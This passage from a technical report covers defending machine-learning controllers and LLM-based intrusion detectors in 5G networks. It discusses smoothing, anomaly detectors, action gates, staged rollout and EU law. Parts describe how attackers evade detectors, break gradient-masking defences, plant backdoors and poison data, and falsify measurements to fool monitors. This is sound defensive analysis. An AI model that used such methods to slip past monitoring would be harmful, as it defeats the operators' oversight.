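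The defender can only estimate p. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, used 20 noisy copies to find the leading label and another 200 to estimate its share, then calculated a lower bound on that share with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 200 copies agree, the bound is 96.6%, so R can be at most 0.46. If the bound is one half or less, the system gives no answer.

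Li tested the method on two language models that classify network flows written out as text. Li added noise only to features that a sender sets directly, such as packet counts and header sizes. The table shows the share of test flows that the system classified correctly, with a guarantee that the classification holds even if each of those features changes by up to 0.05.

| Dataset | Features with noise | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
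|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 65.0% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022, standard training | 27 of 83 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| RT-IoT2022, twice as many noisy training copies | 27 of 83 | 65.5% | 64.9% |

Smoothing was of little use until the models were trained on noisy examples. Accuracy fell only modestly. On CIC-IDS-2018, Llama's fell from about 84% before noisy training to 82% with smoothing. But the smoothed system gave no answer for 8% of flows, and an operator has to decide whether to block those or let them through.

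The guarantee also assumes that all the other features stay fixed. A sender who adds packets usually changes the packets per second as well, and Li left such indirect features without noise. Real traffic could therefore fall outside the guarantee even when the attacker changes very little. Adding noise to every feature would close this gap, but the effect on results varies by dataset. At a radius of 0.05, a Llama model trained and tested with noise in every feature was correct with a guarantee on 57% of CIC-IDS-2018 flows, compared with 76% for the narrower method. On HIKARI-2021, the figures were 99% and 82%.

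### Anomaly detectors and ensembles

An anomaly detector scores each input by how unusual it is and holds back the highest-scoring ones. Its designer may be able to guarantee a rate of false alarms, but cannot guarantee that the detector will catch a new attack.

A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on how often the operator checks it. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTwin*, ran detectors on series of 5,000 measurements in which nothing was wrong. A conventional test that allowed a 5% error rate raised a false alarm in 4.8% of series when they checked it once at the end, but in 51.2% when they checked it after every measurement. Their own detector, which adds up evidence over time and accounts for repeated checks, raised a false alarm in 2.3% of series under constant checking.

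An ensemble is a group of models that vote. *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (Perin, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) recommends ensembles and uncertainty estimates because they make a system less overconfident and help it flag manipulated inputs. How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If an attack misleads each of three models 20% of the time, independently, it misleads the majority 10.4% of the time. If the same inputs mislead all three, the figure stays at 20%. Attacks often transfer between models, so three networks trained on the same data may be little better than one. Adding a model that uses different measurements, or a hand-written rule, makes shared mistakes less likely.

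### Time and memory

These estimates follow from how often each defence has to run a model:

| Defence | Work per decision | Extra memory | 10 ms control loop | Microcontroller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, as in Li's tests | 220 model runs | Very little | Only if a run takes under 0.05 ms or many run in parallel | Too slow for most uses |
| Learned anomaly detector | One extra model run | One extra model | Possible with a small model | Possible with a very small model |
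| Ensemble of three | Three model runs | Two extra models | Possible with small models | Often too large |

Li rules out real-time use of the smoothed language models. Smaller models are faster but can still be too slow. The slowest set-up in the microcontroller experiments by Huckelberry and colleagues needed about a quarter of a second per image, so 220 runs would take 54 seconds. That is just fast enough for a parking sensor that reports once a minute, but too slow for a camera watching a gate. Adversarial training suits such devices better because all its extra computation happens before the model is installed on them.

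*Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* measures the delay added by its three safeguards for the RIC, one of which is a learned detector for falsified KPMs. Together they add less than 80 milliseconds in a network with 500 devices, which is short enough for a one-second control loop but too long for a 10-millisecond one.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

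Suppose a detector gives each input x an anomaly score a(x) and raises an alarm above a threshold t. Attacks designed before the detector existed take no account of that score, so many of them set it off. An attacker who knows about the detector looks for a change δ that does as much damage as possible without an alarm:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and a(x + δ) ≤ t

The second condition leaves the attacker fewer choices. The damage that is still possible shows how much the detector is worth.

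Some defences only make harmful inputs harder to find. If a system rounds its inputs, a tiny change usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction to follow. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences, found that seven relied on such effects, and completely broke six of those. An attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, average the gradient over many draws if the defence adds noise, and attack all the members of an ensemble together.

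In the federated-learning tests described earlier, Krum stopped nearly every ordinary backdoor but almost none of the adaptive ones. Keeping a defence secret is not a safe alternative, because a supplier may sell the same xApp to many operators and an attacker needs to study only one copy.

Smoothing needs testing against attackers who know the method only outside its radius, because the proof covers every attack within it. Li tried attacks prepared on a surrogate model, and smoothing cut their success rate on CIC-IDS-2018 by an average of 7.5 percentage points. Those attacks did not account for the noise that smoothing adds, so a better-informed attacker might do more damage.

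### Measurements that an attacker cannot rewrite

The second aim, limiting the harm, starts with protecting the data. If a malicious xApp replaces a record in the RIC's database, the attack works only if the next application accepts the false record. A base station could attach to each measurement a cryptographic code computed with a key that no xApp holds, so that the application reading the measurement could detect any change. The code would also have to cover the time and a serial number, or the attacker could replace a new record with an old, unaltered one. Computing such a code takes little processing, even on a microcontroller.

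The RIC converts the base station's data before storing it, so the original code does not match the converted record. The conversion service would have to check the original and attach its own code, so anyone who took over that service could approve false records. Authentication also does not protect against a jammer or a dishonest operator, because the measurement is already wrong when the base station signs it.

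In the multi-layer framework, the controller authenticates each xApp by challenging it to compute a digital fingerprint of its running code and comparing the answer with a trusted list. This could expose an xApp that someone altered after installation, but a tampered xApp that kept a clean copy of its code might still produce the right answer from that copy.

### Cross-checks from independent sources

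An operator can compare a cell's reported load with the traffic the 5G core forwards to that cell's phones. The check is useful if an attacker would need separate access to falsify each figure. Two xApps that read the same database record are not independent sources, because an attacker who falsifies that record can mislead both.

Sources that have not been tampered with also disagree. The O-RAN specification for KPMs defines how to encode a report, but each supplier decides how to calculate the numbers in it. Zhang and colleagues built a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of a network updated with live measurements, and connected it to 5G software that shares none of the twin's code. In undisturbed runs, the average error after continuous correction was between 0.2% and 4.9%, depending on the measurement. If an operator sets the alarm at 5% to avoid false alarms, an attacker can falsify measurements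 without triggering it by keeping the discrepancy below 5%.

Operators also have to measure the effect of a safety command to know whether it worked, because confirmations can be wrong or missing. In one open-source 5G system, the software that receives control commands reported success without passing them to the scheduler. With equipment that used a newer version of the protocol, the base station carried out a command, but the xApp that sent it received no confirmation.

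### Limits on actions

Before carrying out a decision by the power-saving rApp, a simple program can predict the load on the cells that would stay on:

predicted load = current load + traffic from the cells to be switched off

Suppose a coverage cell is 50% loaded and two capacity cells each carry traffic equal to 40% of the coverage cell's capacity. Switching off both capacity cells would load the coverage cell to 50 + 40 + 40 = 130%, and switching off one would load it to 90%. With a limit of 80%, the program blocks both actions. The limit applies whether an attacker misled the rApp or the rApp made an ordinary mistake.

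The limit works only if its load figures come from a source the attacker cannot write to. If an attacker changes both capacity cells' figures to 10%, the predicted load is 70%, and the limit allows a shutdown that raises the actual load to 130%. If the limit uses traffic counts from the 5G core instead, false records in the controller's database can still mislead the rApp but do not affect the limit.

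The simple sum is also slightly too low, because phones that move to a more distant cell have a weaker signal and need more radio capacity for the same data. If this raised their demand by a fifth, switching off one cell would load the coverage cell to 98% rather than 90%.

An operator can limit other actions in the same way. Lacava and colleagues studied a backdoored xApp that cut a broadband user to three blocks of radio capacity. A minimum of ten blocks would have prevented this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places such guards beside the fast xApp and leaves training and the analysis of long-term changes to slower rApps. It also recommends that designs distinguish the action a model proposed from the one the system carried out. A sudden rise in the difference between the two would be a useful warning.

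Checking a language-model agent's actions against official approval records limits the harm the agent can do if it is misled. In *Graph-Symbolic Policy Enforcement and Control (G-SPEC)*, Vijay and Ethiraj (2025) likewise propose verifying an agent's plan with fixed rules.

Someone still has to choose the limits. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions* (2026) presents a method that learns from experience which control actions are safe. On a 5G testbed, it needed up to ten times fewer samples than earlier methods. But if the limits come from measurements, an attacker who falsifies those measurements may be able to change the limits too.

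### A gate tested on cell shutdowns

OpenTwin includes a more flexible version of the load limit. When an xApp proposes putting a cell to sleep, a model predicts the load and signal quality that would follow. The gate adds a margin for error and approves the action only if the whole range is safe. For example, suppose the limit is 50% load and the model predicts 45%. If the margin is 8% of the prediction, the load could reach 48.6% and the gate approves, but with a 15% margin it could reach 51.8% and the gate refuses.

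After each decision, the gate compares the prediction with the outcome and adjusts the margin q:

new q = max{0, q + γ × (e − α)}

Here, e is 1 if the error was larger than the margin and 0 otherwise, α is the error rate the operator accepts, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, each error outside the margin widens it by 0.9 points, and each error inside narrows it by 0.1 points. The margin settles where about one error in ten falls outside it. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the share of all decisions that are unsafe approvals is at most about α, even if conditions change.

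In simulation, an xApp without the gate broke the safety limits in 34.6% of decisions under normal conditions and 11.1% when conditions drifted. The researchers recorded no unsafe approvals with the gate as they varied α from 0.02 to 0.30. However, the gate reduced the energy saving under drifting conditions from 11.1% to at most 6.1%.

A further 210 simulated runs show how cautious the gate is. With α = 0.30, it approved 47% of the safe actions and achieved 40% of the possible saving. Of the actions it approved, 7.7% were unsafe. The proven limit does not rule this out, because it applies to unsafe approvals as a share of all decisions, including refusals.

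The researchers also tested the gate on proposals from a deliberately unsafe policy, a fair stand-in for a misled xApp. The gate approved 1.9% of them, compared with 26.5% of those from a safe policy. Each check took about 7.5 microseconds, and a complete update took at most about 1.2 milliseconds, so the gate fits a 10-millisecond loop. The full simulation behind the twin takes minutes, but it only has to run when the twin no longer matches the network.

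On real radio equipment, the gate had to keep a device's download speed above 30 megabits per second while the signal was weakened in steps. It approved reductions of up to 30 decibels and refused 35 and 40. When the researchers bypassed the gate, the 40-decibel step pushed the speed below the minimum, but the 35-decibel step kept it just above, so the gate had refused one safe step and approved no unsafe ones.

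None of these tests included falsified measurements. The gate learns its margin from the kind of reports that the attacks in earlier sections alter. If an attacker falsified the reports both before and after an action, the predictions could look accurate while users lost service. The proof applies to the outcome the network reports, so it does not cover this case.

### Falling back to a simple rule

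If a check fails, the operator can switch from the model to a conventional method. For example, the power-saving system could leave every cell on, which wastes electricity but keeps users connected. Dang and colleagues recommend fallback or rollback policies for safety-critical systems.

A misled model can still perform better than its fallback. In the simulation by Balakrishnan and colleagues, the jammed xApp still outperformed the simple rule, so switching to the rule would have made service worse. The rule would have been better only against direct changes to the xApp's inputs. The comparison assumes that the attack does not affect the rule.

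An attacker might also set off alarms on purpose to force the switch to the fallback. A network should therefore be able to run on its fallback for days, and an engineer should investigate the cause before turning the model back on. *VeriRAN*, by Basaran and Dressler, addresses a similar situation in networks run by several learning agents. In its design, software verifies decisions at run time as measurements become unreliable.

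### Staged release and rollback

A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces, because of poisoning or an ordinary mistake. In a staged release, the new model first receives live data without controlling anything, and engineers compare its decisions with those of the old one. It then controls a few cells, and is given more if nothing goes wrong. In a network of 10,000 cells, a first stage of 1% limits a bad model to 100 cells.

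This can reveal a model that performs worse overall, but it would probably miss a backdoor, because the attacker can wait until the model controls every cell before presenting the trigger. Gradual poisoning, as in the earlier camera example, is also hard to detect if engineers compare each model only with the previous one, so they should keep much older versions for comparison.

Rolling back a model is harder if the device refuses old versions to prevent downgrade attacks, because the supplier then has to release the old model again under a new version number. The operator also has to find and remove the poisoned data, or the next round of training will reproduce the fault. The OpenTwin tests checked individual actions, not new model versions, so they do not show how often a staged release would catch poisoning.

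### TwinGuard and other learned defenders

Fixed rules may miss unexpected attacks, so researchers are also building defences that learn. *TwinGuard* (Gupta, O'Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) combines a digital twin with reinforcement learning to protect open radio networks. The twin updates every few milliseconds, and the reinforcement-learning component looks for suspicious behaviour and chooses a response.

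According to the University of Surrey's *AI-powered defence system stops 5G cyber-attacks in a fraction of a second*, the team tested TwinGuard in a simulated O-RAN network with several cells and in a virtual 5G core. One attack flooded the network with false signals about phones moving between cells, and in the other a malicious application flooded the controller with requests for data. TwinGuard detected and blocked attacks in under 100 milliseconds in both environments, but its developer gives a figure of under 10 milliseconds in the same announcement. Only the lower figure would suit the fastest xApps.

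Judging whether a defender is safe to use requires more than its speed. *Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (2026) lists what a test of a twin-based flood detector should report: labelled attacks, the exact response, counts of detections and false alarms, the time until the response takes effect, and how much harmless traffic is lost. Of these, the university's announcement of TwinGuard gives only the attacks and the time, and it does not describe any attack on TwinGuard itself.

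Such an attack is plausible. *What is ORAN Digital Twin?*, a project page from Surrey and three other British universities, lists two new risks of adding twins to O-RAN: false data sent to the twin and direct changes to its model. For example, an attacker without permission to block applications could get the defender to block a legitimate one by making it appear to flood the controller.

A learned defender therefore needs limits on what it can do. An operator could let it slow applications but not remove them, end each block after a few minutes unless a person renews it, and exempt emergency services. A fair test would include an attacker who knows how the defender works and tries both to evade it and to make it restrict legitimate users.

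### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

Two European laws create binding duties, mostly for suppliers. The EU AI Act puts strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Suppliers of these systems must take suitable measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. Organisations that use these systems must follow the instructions for use, monitor the systems and assign people to oversee them.

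Many of the models in this report probably fall outside that category. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, and it excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A model that shuts down a water utility's pump before a pipe bursts would probably count as a safety component, but a power-saving rApp, an IDS or TwinGuard probably would not.

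Under the original text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpone that date for this group of systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as connected cameras and much of the software sold for networks. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties, including secure design and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. The law's definition of a vulnerability may cover a model that crafted inputs can mislead, but a manufacturer can report such an attack only if it recognises that an attack caused the model's error.

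Operators commonly make 3GPP specifications a condition of purchase, although the specifications are not laws. 3GPP's security specification for 5G covers which core functions may obtain analytics data and trained models. It controls access but barely addresses whether a model resists misleading data. The O-RAN rules on signed packages have a similar purpose and the same gap.

ETSI's baseline for AI security, EN 304 223, is a voluntary European standard. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal and include security testing before release. An operator can make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

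An advisory council to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has reported on security in future 6G networks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *6G Could Introduce New Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Report Finds* (2026), the council lists manipulated algorithms and system-level failures among the risks of AI, and warns that complex networks could make threats harder to detect in real time. The report's advice to policymakers and companies is not binding.

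Guidance also leaves operators to decide which attacks matter most. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) make this point about NIST's guidance in *FRAME*. Users of their tool answer questions about a system and one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and the tool then ranks attacks by feasibility, likely harm and published success rates. They tried it on six applications, including an email security system. Its rankings depend partly on laboratory success rates, which often describe the attacker's best case.

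None of these laws, standards or reports sets a pass mark for a model under attack. They do not specify a perturbation budget, what the attacker knows, or how much service a network may lose when a model is wrong. An operator who wants such a test has to write it into the purchase contract. For the power-saving rApp, the contract could require that no cell exceed 80% load when an attacker controls every record the rApp reads.
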